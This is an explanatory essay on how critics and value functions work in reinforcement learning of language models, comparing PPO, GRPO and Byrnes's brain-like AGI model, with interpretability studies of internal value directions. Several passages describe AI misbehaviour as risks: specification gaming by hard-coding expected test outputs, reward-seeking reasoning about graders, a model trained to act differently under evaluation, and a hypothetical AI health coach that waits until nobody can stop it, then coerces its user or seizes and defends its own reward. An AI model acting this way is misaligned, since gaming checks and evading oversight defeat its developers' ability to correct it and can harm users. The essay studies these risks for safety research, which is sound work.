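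The group's mean includes the answer's own score, so it isn't strictly independent of what the model chose. Lambert describes a related method that avoids this by comparing each answer with the average of the others. In the example, the others average 1/3 for a correct answer, so its advantage is 2/3 instead of 1/2, and a wrong answer's advantage is −2/3 instead of −1/2. With groups of four, leaving out the answer's own score always multiplies the advantages by 4/3, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

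Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all four answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) illustrates the problem with an answer that begins correctly and goes wrong later. Training makes the correct early steps less likely along with the mistake. This error tends to average out over many samples, since good steps appear more often in answers that succeed, but it still slows learning.

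A critic can divide the credit for an answer among its steps. Suppose a correct answer has two steps and earns a reward of 1. The critic estimates a 0.5 chance of success before the first step and 0.9 after it. The temporal-difference errors are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the first step and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the second. If the model had made a mistake in the second step and earned 0, the first step would still get +0.4, but the second would get −0.9.

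| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, group mean of 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct answer, critic | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Mistake in the second step, group mean of 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mistake in the second step, critic | +0.4 | −0.9 |

PPO has a setting, λ, that determines how much the credit for a step depends on the critic's later estimates. The table uses λ = 0. At λ = 1, each step's credit is the final reward minus the estimate just before that step, so the correct answer's steps would get 0.5 and 0.1. The critic is then only a baseline, and its errors add noise without changing what the model learns on average. At lower settings, using the estimate after the step can reduce noise, but that estimate depends on what the model just chose, so an error in it can make the model learn the wrong thing.

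Real critics are often worse than the one in the example. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that they can distinguish between answers but fail to track changes in value within a single answer, which it calls value flattening. *TPPO* (2026) compares the critic's estimates with estimates from sampled outcomes and shows steps where the critic gets the direction of the change wrong, such as by rating a step as harmful when it made success more likely. So the credit assignment a developer loses by removing the critic may be much less precise than the theory suggests.

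### Why critics disappeared and came back

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek successfully trained its R1 model with GRPO in 2025. They did so because critics take up a lot of memory, complicate the software and often give unreliable estimates. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) lists reasoning models from Kimi and MiniMax among the systems trained without a value network. In Lambert's survey of 2025 technical reports, MiniMax-M1 used CISPO, another method that takes its baseline from a group of answers, and Qwen 3 followed a recipe similar to R1's. These reports mostly cover models with public weights, so they don't show what companies with closed models do.

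Some developers have since brought critics back for agents, which are language models that work through long tasks with tools. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method that helped train the open model GLM-5.2. Some attempts at a long task take much longer than others, and GRPO can't learn from any attempt in a group until the slowest one finishes. Many real environments also allow only one attempt, and GRPO can't learn from a group of one. *Li²SAO* (2026) points out that the mean is then the attempt's own score, so the advantage is always zero.

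SAO therefore uses a critic to learn from single attempts. Hou and colleagues found that the critic needed a lot of training beforehand and two updates for every update to the policy. On BeyondAIME, a competition mathematics test, a model trained with SAO solved 74.8% of the problems, compared with 70.8% for one trained with a version of GRPO that used the same stabilizing technique. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt gave clearly worse results.

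Wei and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs on simple simulated machines, math problems and agents that type commands into a computer. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. For the computer agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, but the methods tied with 2,048. The critic let PPO with 128 attempts match GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, 91 hours on a graphics processor instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computing than PPO for the same performance. The agent results are less certain than the others because the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition.

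They explain this pattern by separating an update's error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance / B

Increasing B, the number of attempts per update, reduces the variance but not the bias. A critic usually lowers the variance and adds some bias, so it helps most when attempts are scarce. Updates have higher variance on longer tasks, and in the simulated machines GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on those tasks.

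Both methods estimate the same gradient of the same reward. Replacing a critic with a group average changes how many attempts the training needs, but not what it rewards. Neither method prevents specification gaming. Suppose the four answers in the earlier example are programs, and one of the two that scored 1 only looks up the outputs that the tests expect. GRPO raises the probability of that program as much as that of the genuine solution. A good critic's estimate of success would rise when the model started to copy the expected outputs, so those lines would get most of the credit.

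### Choosing while acting

One way to see what a value function does is to imagine removing it from a trained system. Without its value function, MuZero would have much less information about which positions are good when choosing moves. In Byrnes's model, a person without a valence signal would have no way to keep one thought and reject another. Removing the value function from a language model trained with PPO would not change what it writes, because PPO uses the value function only during training.

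Editing the critic leads to the same contrast as removing it. Suppose programmers try the plan for mediocre alignment on a PPO critic by raising its estimate by 0.3 whenever the text so far mentions human flourishing. If training is over, the edit has no effect. If training continues at λ = 1, the edit still has no effect on average, because it only changes a baseline. If training continues at λ = 0, the step that first mentions human flourishing gets 0.3 too much credit, so the model learns to mention it more often, as if the reward function included a bonus for using certain words. In the brain model, the same edit would immediately change which plans the agent carries out.

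The critic's estimates still affect the policy after the critic is removed. If the critic consistently gave low credit to steps that led toward a dangerous plan, the model became less likely to write those steps. This is a learned habit, whereas the person who refuses an addictive drug has an assessor that scores the idea as it comes up. A model whose critic was removed after training might also refuse, but something in the policy would have to produce the refusal.

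The limit comes from how developers use the critic, since its estimates could serve other purposes. *Unlocking the Critic* took a critic from an ordinary PPO run on math problems, froze it, and used its estimates as the only reward for further training. The same critic also served as the baseline and predicted whether unfinished answers would succeed. The language model at first did better than one trained with ordinary PPO, but then lost the gain. It may have learned to get high estimates from the critic without solving more problems, which is the risk Byrnes sees in optimizing hard against any imperfect evaluator. Developers can also use value estimates to guide the model's writing directly, which Lambert calls value-guided sampling, but standard PPO doesn't do this.

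### Frozen weights

Byrnes's argument that an AI's desires would drift after testing depends on continued teaching. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before they release it. Lambert (2026) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that the weights don't update while the model generates text. Each new conversation therefore starts with the same network that the developers tested. Reading the philosophy book that changed the values of Byrnes's imaginary AGI would not change a language model's weights.

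A model with fixed weights can still behave very differently from one situation to the next, because its state is the text in its context, and its policy can respond differently as that text grows. Hou and colleagues let their coding agents work for up to 300 turns with a context of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Late in such a task, the agent may be responding mostly to material that nobody saw when they tested it. If it read the philosophy book on turn 20, its argument could still influence what the agent does on turn 280.

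That influence ends with the task unless the agent saves something. Many agents can write notes to a file and read them in later sessions. If an agent wrote down that rocks matter as much as people, it would have that sentence in its context at the start of the next session and might act on it. The notes are in ordinary language, so people can read and delete them, which they can't do with a changed desire in a brain. But an agent that records which tactics worked and follows its own advice next time continues to learn to some extent, even though its weights don't change. It is less clear whether notes can also change a model's aims, and this depends partly on where those aims come from.

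Freezing the weights also removes a protection, because a frozen language model doesn't get the corrections that would limit misgeneralization in a brain-like AGI. If training taught it to please people when its developers wanted it to be honest, its weights won't change even if users are disappointed with it for a year. Byrnes thinks language model researchers worry too much about misgeneralization, but by his own reasoning their worry is justified, because their models stop learning on release.

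The developers can still collect examples of what went wrong and train a new version. The weights then change in separate steps, and the developers can test each version before release. This could change if models are trained during everyday use. Hou and colleagues tested SAO in a simulation of online learning, where a model has to adapt to a changing environment, and reported that learning from single attempts worked especially well there. A model that learned this way after release could drift as Byrnes fears. It would probably also need a critic, because the same everyday situation rarely occurs eight times, so there would rarely be a group of results to average.

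### Which claims depend on which job

The table assumes a language model with frozen weights that trained without a critic.

| Claim about brain-like AGI | Job it depends on | What happens to it in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| The AI exploits loopholes in its reward function | Credit assignment | It still applies, because a group average can take over the job |
| Behaviorist rewards teach it to avoid being caught | Credit assignment | It still applies if the model tries undetected cheating during training |
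| It plans schemes that last longer than the period its rewards cover | Choice | Something else has to evaluate the plans |
| A mistaken value approves a new plan before the reward can correct it | Choice | Something else has to evaluate the plan, and no correction follows in use |
| It foresees that controlling its own reward would score well | Choice | Something else has to evaluate the plan |
| Programmers can set its goals by editing the critic | Choice, by a part they can edit separately | They have no critic to edit |
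| Experience in use corrects its values | Continued teaching | It fails until the developers retrain the model |
| Its desires drift after testing | Continued teaching | It fails for the weights, but context and saved notes can still change behavior |
| Watching people teaches it facts but not wants | None of the three | It depends on whether imitating text can produce wants |

A PPO critic never chose among plans, so we can't reject the claims about choice because most language models now train without a critic, or support them by pointing to a model that did train with PPO. The claims hold only if something else evaluates plans while the model is running, and the most obvious place to look is inside the policy network.

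## Is there a separate seat of motivation inside a language model?

A policy network could contain something that works like a critic even if its developers never trained one. The brain in Byrnes's model needs separate assessors because its innate circuits can't interpret learned concepts. A language model doesn't need them for that reason, because its training algorithm calculates a correction for every weight and can change the model's behavior without going through a single evaluator. Developers who want to read or adjust a model's motives therefore can't assume that there is one place to do it.

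### Many influences instead of one evaluator

Some theories of human motivation do not include a separate seat of motivation. The best known in AI safety is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. They draw heavily on Byrnes and, like him, assume that the cortex learns from scratch and that innate circuits reward it. But they define a value as any learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, which they call a shard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was a postdoc, describes a person who gets a reward from seeing a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and so forms a friendship shard that makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations.

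*Shard Theory*, an overview from the same research program, describes shards as subcircuits of a neural network. Its example is a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue by accident. Innate circuits respond to the sugar and strengthen whatever computations were active just before, including one that responds to a bright red disk in the middle of his view. If crying then brings a lollipop within reach, the circuit that made him cry gets stronger too, and the two circuits join into a larger shard. By adulthood some shards are complex enough to plan, and the overview models them as negotiating over what the person does. For example, someone might turn down a famous law school because going there would make them more egotistical and harm their other values.

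The overview also uses shards to explain inconsistent behavior, such as that of a person who avoids bars and then goes on a binge. Suppose a drinking shard adds 5 to the score for having a drink when a glass is in view and 1 otherwise, while the person's other shards subtract 3. The total is −2 at home and +2 in a bar, so the person stays sober until they see a drink.

However, this total functions like a value function that takes the situation into account. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in a comment on Pope and Turner's essay. He compared their theory to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates the value of a position. The value estimate comes from a neural network, so it also learns to vary with the situation. Roger asked what shard theory predicts that an ordinary value network doesn't.

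Byrnes has defended a single score for a more basic reason. When a reader suggested that people have several independent value systems, he replied that a person who could sit on the couch or go to the gym has to do one or the other. He argued that the brain must therefore weigh the considerations against each other somehow, and that a single signal is the only solution he has heard of that makes sense to him. He speculates that even a swimming bacterium combines food, toxins and temperature into one measure of how well it is doing. An agent with a single score can still have several goals. If its reward were log(eating) + log(social status), each further meal would add less than the last, so the agent would spend time on both.

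Shard theory has other gaps as an account of people and animals. The overview admits that the theory can't easily explain why people get better over their lives at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, since the innate circuits that assign credit don't improve. *Shard Theory*, a separate essay comparing the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience, objects that it leaves out top-down influences on learning, which could make values less local. A defender of the theory conceded that it doesn't predict the salt-deprived rats' behavior very well, because the rats were drawn to the cue before salt had ever been rewarding to them.

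These gaps matter less for language models, which don't have innate circuits. But a language model also has to combine its learned influences, and it does so at its output, where every possible next token gets a score that determines its probability. The output scores tokens such as "Sure" and "No", but not the plans they would begin. The dispute over shards therefore raises the empirical question of whether anything inside the network evaluates whole plans or outcomes before the output scores the tokens.

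### Values as concepts

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that human values are mostly concepts that people learn through language. In his account, the cortex learns a concept such as justice by predicting sensory input, much as a language model learns from text. He considers these values only loosely connected to innate drives. Once people have food and shelter, he argues, their innate rewards become too sparse to guide most decisions, so they adopt concepts from their culture as goals. He thinks this explains why people's values are often contradictory, and why a book or a conversation can change them.

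If Millidge is right, a language model could learn much of the content of human values from text alone, but it would still need something to turn those concepts into action. He attributes this in people partly to simple reinforcement learning and partly to the prefrontal cortex, which he compares to a controller that learns to prompt a language model through a long task.

Byrnes replied that innate rewards don't become sparse when people are warm and fed, because he counts impressing one's friends as an innate reward, like eating when hungry. He also doubted that words matter so much, since people have no trouble valuing one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other. Millidge answered that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which he thinks mostly correspond to language.

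Byrnes and Millidge disagreed less about language models. Byrnes was open to the idea that linguistic concepts are enough to specify what such a model should value. He said that if he expected language models with RLHF to become AGI, as he thought Millidge did, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus and find something else to do. Millidge said he expected AGI to be a language model at the center of a larger system, with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks.

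Their pictures of how concepts get their value may also be the same. Millidge places concepts in a space where related ones are close together and some have good or bad associations. Byrnes imagines that an active concept slightly activates related ones, which then affect the valence, and he wondered whether the two descriptions were mathematically equivalent. In the simplest case they are. If h lists the activity of every neuron and w lists the weight that the assessor gives to each, then

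valence = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

This is the calculation from the cake example, with many neurons in place of one concept. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the valence is high when the activity points in that direction. So if a language model has a simple assessor, it might be a direction inside the network, and researchers have methods for finding such directions.

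### A test for an assessor

A direction that goes up when things are going well could still be irrelevant to what the model does. A thermometer rises when the room gets warmer, but holding a match to it doesn't heat the room. To count as an assessor in Byrnes's sense, a part of a language model should meet three conditions:

- It scores options, such as plans or possible answers.
- Its score causes the choice, so changing only the score changes which option the model picks.
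- Training it changes what the model wants, including in new situations.

The valence assessor in the brain model is a separate seat of motivation by definition. A PPO critic isn't, because it scores unfinished answers but has no effect on them once training is over. The token scores at a model's output determine its choices, but they rate possible next words rather than the results of a plan, so we can't use them to make the model value human flourishing.

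The condition about training requires more than a score that changes during training. Ordinary training changes the whole network, and a score inside it may change as a side effect. That would show that the score reflects what the model has learned to do, but not that changing the score alone could have produced the same behavior.

### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an internal value function in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They needed text in which the chance of success suddenly improves at a known point, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations about a guessing game. In the game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback after each attempt. The player discovers the rule between the second and sixth paragraphs and always follows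 it afterwards.

In the first paragraph after the discovery, the player might write that they just ate a sandwich, add a dash, and say that they loved it. The dash satisfies the rule, so the player's prospects are better after it than before. For each conversation, the researchers took Qwen's average internal activity on the tokens after this point and subtracted its average on the tokens before it. The mean of these differences is the value axis:

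v = mean over conversations of (average activity after − average activity before)

A passage has a high value if Qwen's activity while processing it points in a similar direction to v.

The researchers built the axis from 50 rules and tested it on 25 others. In the best layers, it separated the tokens before the key point from those after it with an AUROC above 0.95. This means that a random token from after the key point has a higher value on the axis than a random token from before it more than 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But the tokens after the key point also come later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly reflect their position.

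The results on other tasks are harder to explain that way. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then asked it whether each answer was correct. The value just before it replied helped predict whether it would express confidence, with a score above 0.75. Values were also lower in attempts where Qwen backtracked with a phrase like "Wait" or "Actually", and they dropped sharply just before it backtracked.

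Correct programs also scored higher on the axis than damaged versions of them. Shuffling the lines lowered the score most consistently, followed by replacing the variable names with single letters. Single-letter names don't stop a program from working, yet they lowered the score more consistently than real bugs did, so the axis may partly measure how orderly or familiar the code looks.

The researchers tested whether the axis affects behavior by steering Qwen, which means adding a multiple of v to its activity as it worked. Steering toward high value made Qwen backtrack less and say more often that its answer would be right. Steering toward low value had the opposite effects. On programming problems, steering toward high value produced shorter solutions with fewer comments, while steering toward low value produced long solutions with rambling explanations.

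The closest resemblance to the brain model is that Qwen tends to keep or abandon an approach depending on its value, much as valence determines whether a thought lasts. A language model that writes out its reasoning could choose between plans this way, starting on one, dropping it and trying the next.

But steering made Qwen more likely to persist with whatever it was already doing, without making it favor any particular goal. Jiang and colleagues describe the axis as an estimate of whether the current strategy will succeed, which is different from wanting something. A burglar may be confident that he can open a safe and still decide not to. In a chess program the two coincide because its only goal is to win, but a language model's goal changes with almost every prompt.

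### Choosing a word

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Before training, the axis gave the target word the highest value in 21% of trials, which is close to chance. Afterward it did so in 36.2%, even though the training did not use the axis. Training ten other versions to avoid a word had a smaller effect in the other direction, and the avoided word came last in 27.3% of trials instead of 21.9%.

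The training changed the models' choices much more than it changed their values. They picked the preferred word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterward. If that word ranked first on the value axis in only 36.2% of trials, then in at least half of all trials the model picked it even though another word had a higher value on the axis. Something other than the value axis must account for most of the preference.

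A direct test gave a similar result. In the original Qwen, the researchers raised the value of one option where it appeared in the user's prompt. This didn't make Qwen pick the option more often. Qwen picked it about 38% of the time without steering, and less often when they pushed the value far up or down.

This is evidence against the value axis being an assessor, but it isn't decisive. In the brain model, an assessor scores a thought while the person is having it. A word in a list isn't yet something the model is considering or has started to do. Jiang and colleagues interpret the result similarly. They also found that DPO raised the preferred word's value in the model's own response but hardly changed it in the prompt. A fairer test would raise the value of one option while the model was considering it in its written reasoning, and lower the value of the others. The existing results support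 only the narrower claim that the axis affects persistence.

The researchers found a better candidate for a preference signal. They compared Qwen's activity on the first paragraph after the player received a +1 with its activity on the paragraph before, and called the resulting direction the boundary axis. They suggest that it represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to please the user. When they steered an option in the prompt along this axis, Qwen picked it 44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%. The value axis is a partial control, because it shows that steering an option's tokens doesn't automatically make the model pick it.

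The boundary axis therefore scores options, and its score causes some choices. But the effect is 6.4 percentage points, averaged over ten words, in a task where the model only has to name an item. This doesn't show whether the axis would influence a decision about how to carry out a long project. The researchers also didn't train the axis by itself and check whether that gave the model a new preference.

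Andy Han, the philosopher David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov found a similar direction in a 2026 study that Jiang and colleagues cite. They call it a functional welfare axis, and reinforcement learning recruits it. Steering along it also changes backtracking and stated confidence on several kinds of task. This agreement makes it less likely that the value axis is an accident of the guessing game, but the effects again concern how a model continues, not which of several things it chooses.

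### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, started from a theoretical reason to expect values inside a policy. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, the best policy satisfies

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of state s, and τ sets how random the policy is. A policy this good must contain some information about values. For example, if τ is 1 and the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their Q values differ by log 4, or about 1.4.

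But the equation doesn't determine V. Adding 10 to every value in the example would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the model could choose well between the answers without estimating whether either was likely to succeed. Xu and colleagues present the argument as motivation, not proof, and they look for V in their experiments.

Researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the activity of a language model's neurons whether its answer would be correct. Then they removed neurons from the probe's input, starting with those it relied on least. The predictions stayed about as accurate until less than 1% of the neurons remained. The researchers call these remaining neurons value neurons. They used a similar probe to find what they call dopamine neurons, which predict how much each paragraph of an answer raises or lowers the chance of success.

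Before the model has written anything, the value neurons predict success only moderately well. Across four models and two sets of questions, their average separation score was 0.67, compared with 0.52 for the models' own stated confidence. But question length alone scored 0.62, and for one model it predicted success better than the neurons did. By the end of an answer, the neurons' score was mostly above 0.8.

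A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested the model without these neurons. They set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on math problems. The table gives the model's accuracy on 500 math problems, averaged over four layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
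| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that help a probe predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons that a standard pruning method rates as important | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

The damage was also selective. In one layer, removing the value neurons cut accuracy on grade-school math from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on multiple-choice science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

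Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. Some of the selected neurons may also be unusually active, and removing those could disrupt the network whatever they represent. Such general damage could also explain why math suffered more than factual recall, since a math solution can fail at any of its many steps, while a factual answer is often only a few words long.

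Even without these problems, the experiment would show only that the model needs the neurons to reason, not that they supply its motives. If someone can't do arithmetic after a head injury, we wouldn't conclude that they no longer want to get the right answer. Disabling a motivational part should change what the model tries to do, for example by making it give up or pursue another goal.

The value neurons do worse than the boundary axis on the test for an assessor. They contain an estimate of whether the model will succeed, but the researchers didn't test whether raising one option's score makes the model choose it, or whether training the neurons changes the model's aims. When the researchers used the dopamine neurons to pick the best of several possible next steps, an outside program made the choice.

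Their results do suggest that such estimates originate in pretraining. Two models trained from the same pretrained network in different reinforcement learning runs had value neurons in many of the same places, far more than chance would predict. One of the runs used PPO, so that model had trained alongside a critic. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that pretraining had already set the positions, though the two runs could also have produced similar changes independently.

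### Editing a concept's value

Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment* requires a concept to edit and an evaluator that makes the AI pursue whatever scores well. Byrnes warned that programmers could pick the wrong neurons for the concept. In a language model, they could also pick the wrong evaluator by mistaking a measure of confidence for a measure of desire.

When Jiang and colleagues told their DPO models to use a preferred word in the names of a program's functions and variables, the models wrote fewer comments, as if steered toward high value. Words that a model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect, and other words had neither effect. If programmers raised the value of human flourishing on this axis, the model might just become more confident and less likely to stop and reconsider whenever the subject came up, which would be bad because the AI could easily get the concept wrong.

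The boundary axis would be a better place to try. A convincing experiment would train only the link between one concept and this axis, then give the model long tasks in which nobody mentions the concept. If the model began to arrange its work around the concept anyway, the axis would meet the condition about training. For now, developers can change a model's preferences far more reliably by training the whole network, as the DPO results show, but they lose the precise control that made the plan attractive.

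If a model's values are separate circuits that respond to different situations, as shard theory suggests, an edit might work in conversation but have no effect when the model is writing code. The preferred-words result is some evidence against complete separation, because training on a word list also raised the words' value in ordinary sentences and affected unrelated programming tasks. But it also means that an edit could have side effects in situations nobody thought to test.

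These directions may be more useful for reading a model than for editing it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the value axis could help reveal a model's goals without relying on its self-reports. They tested this on a larger model that other researchers had trained to behave differently when it recognized an evaluation. Prompts that the model had learned to associate with evaluations scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the axis than ordinary prompts, compared with almost no difference before that training. But they could interpret the difference only because they knew how the model had been trained, and even then they had two explanations. The model might associate evaluations with reward, or an evaluation might just have clearer criteria for success.

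The lack of a single editable evaluator weakens Byrnes's proposals more than his warnings. An AI can pursue a harmful plan even if its preferences are spread across the network, just as people, according to shard theory, have desires without a central evaluator. Whether language models develop preferences that lead to such plans depends on what training teaches them to pursue, which could be the reward itself.

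## Does a language model come to pursue its reward?

Policy-gradient training uses the reward only to raise or lower the probability of what a language model has written, so the reward can change the model without the model ever seeing it. The procedure doesn't require the model to pursue a high reward, or even to represent that a reward exists. If a model did come to pursue the reward itself, it would have a reason to take control of whatever computes it. This danger is different from that of a model that learned bad habits from its tests, which might take shortcuts in its code.

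### Reinforcement without a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents probably won't make reward their main goal. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

In one of Turner's examples, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements when the button is pressed, so the updates strengthen habits that connect them. Later the robot learns what the button does. It can now predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often, but nothing in its training has made that outcome attractive. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because it's less obvious that anyone would want a cognition-updater.

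Training favors agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it equally favors anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, every reward fits "reach the goal", "reach red things" and "get reward" equally well. The rewards alone can't determine which of these the agent learns to want.

Some textbook algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward. But the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying everything, and a real-world agent that did so would soon do something fatal. It would also have to travel across the world to try cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. A robot that already wants the trash put away has a further reason not to press its reward button, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about trash.

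Turner does expect agents to have some weaker desire for reward. He thinks most people would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure. Quintin Pope also pointed out that the robot might seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. So even if Turner is right about what the robot wants, it could still do what its owner was worried about.

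He later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods without a built-in world model, and he said in the original that he hadn't analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. That is a large gap here, because pretraining includes text about rewards, graders and AI training, all before the model receives its first reward.

### A plan the agent has never tried

Byrnes agrees that an agent needn't want reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes a simple learning rule that shapes an agent's desires by crediting whatever the agent is thinking about when an unexpected reward arrives. Sometimes the agent will be thinking about the reward signal, but more often about food, friendship or a stubbed toe. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a desire for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one,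 which is a desire for reward alone.

He gives another reason to expect the weak kind. A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain signals in the brain predict it too. But if the thought of candy already predicts a reward of 1 and the reward is 1, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. With no error to correct, the candy keeps its value and the brain signals don't acquire any.

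A planner can still come to want something that has never earned it a reward. In *Self-dialogue*, Byrnes imagines a smoker who first hears of e-cigarettes from a friend, who explains that they satisfy the same craving, cost less and are healthier. A smoker who believes this will want to try one. An AI could come to want control of its reward in the same way.

Byrnes also gives an example for the other side. Someone secretly uses a device to stimulate your brain's reward system whenever you look at wispy clouds, and you come to like looking at them. If that person then told you about the device, you wouldn't immediately lose interest in clouds, and it isn't obvious that you would want to take over the controls. Your desire to look at clouds could compete with a desire to control the device for a long time. Byrnes seems to have become more worried about the second kind of desire. In the essay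 with the demon, he thought a robot might or might not want its reward button, but in *Reward button alignment* he expects a brain-like AGI generally to want the button pressed, much as someone who has had a few doses of an addictive drug wants more.

The difference between Turner's agent and Byrnes's is greatest for very rare actions. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering with its scoring program in any episode, meaning one attempt at a task. Over a million episodes, the expected number of times it happens is

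1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.001

About 999 in 1,000 such training runs would never include the action, so training couldn't reinforce it, however much reward it would have produced. If the action did occur once, and a single update made it ten times as likely, its chance per episode would still be only one in 100 million. A planner, by contrast, can choose an action it has never taken. If it thinks of the action and predicts the result, its critic might score that plan at 0.9 and the usual one at 0.6, and the planner would tamper at the first opportunity.

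The planner does have to think of the plan, but it can consider far more plans than it carries out, and considering an unlikely one takes very little computation.

The calculation also assumes that the chance stays at one in a billion throughout training. A language model's action is usually a long series of smaller choices, and 30 choices with a probability of 1/2 each together have a probability of about one in a billion. Ordinary tasks might separately reward many of the same choices, such as looking for files and editing scripts. If training on those tasks raised each probability to 0.9, the whole series would have a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and would occur roughly 42,000 times in a million episodes. So a policy without a critic can become much more likely to carry out a plan before it has received any reward for that plan. The rare-action argument is strongest for plans that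 share little with what the model does for other reasons.

### Foresight without a critic

Policy-gradient training can also produce a network that does its own learning. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* explains this with a choice between two levers, where only the left one initially gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then freezes its weights and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely.

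Now the experimenter trains a network with memory on a game in which the payoff sometimes moves to the other lever, and shows the network the results of its earlier pulls. With its weights frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times after a change and then switches. Suppose the correct lever pays 80% of the time and the other pays 20%, and the odds that the payoff has just moved start at 1 to 99. Each failed pull is four times as likely if the payoff has moved (0.8 against 0.2), so after four failures the odds are 256 to 99 and switching is worthwhile. The training algorithm contains no model of the levers, but the network it produced behaves as if it had one. If the experimenter also shows the network which lever pays, it can learn to switch without failing first.

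This network sees its rewards. A language model usually doesn't, but it often sees closely related information, such as error messages, test results and instructions about how someone will judge its work. A reasoning model can also write down a prediction before acting on it. It might write that the tests probably cover only three inputs, conclude that a program with three stored answers would pass, and then write that program. The written reasoning serves as both the model of the world and the evaluation of the plan, without a critic.

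A language model can work out what the grader checks and do whatever will pass, even the first time it encounters a particular test. It needs only a general habit of doing this, which training can reinforce on thousands of tasks where it helps. This habit can give the model much of the foresight that Byrnes attributes to a learned value function. It gives the model a method for earning a high score, but whether the model uses that method when nobody has mentioned a score depends on its motives.

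Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. Their training data also includes claims that smart AIs pursue reward, which might lead them to do so. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing its tasks.

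*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy mathematical model of how the habit of reasoning about the grader could spread. In a simplified version, 1% of a language model's answers involve such reasoning, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training favors answers in proportion to their success rate, the odds of this reasoning rise by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per round. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after about 25 rounds. But the language model also gets better at the tasks during training. If its other answers succeed just as often after ten rounds, the habit stops growing at about 6% of answers.

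Training on many kinds of tasks can change this result. It reinforces a trick for one kind of task only on that kind, but it might reinforce reasoning about graders on all of them. In the toy model, a more diverse set of tasks can make up for a much lower starting probability of such reasoning. This requires the reasoning to be useful on average and to carry over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Neither condition is certain, and the author warns against taking the details seriously. A commenter added that if this reasoning works only by drawing on the skills the model already uses for each task, training might as well improve those skills directly. The author also reports that reward-seeking reasoning has already emerged without anyone deliberately training for it, so the starting probability is sometimes high enough.

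Another commenter objected that the essay mixes up whether the AI plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it could change. The commenter's example is an AI health coach with a reward based on its user's heart rate, sleep and steps.

| | The grading process is fixed | The AI can change the grading process |
|---|---|---|
| The AI plans ahead | It waits until nobody can stop it, then forces the user to exercise | It waits until nobody can stop it, then sets its own reward and defends it |
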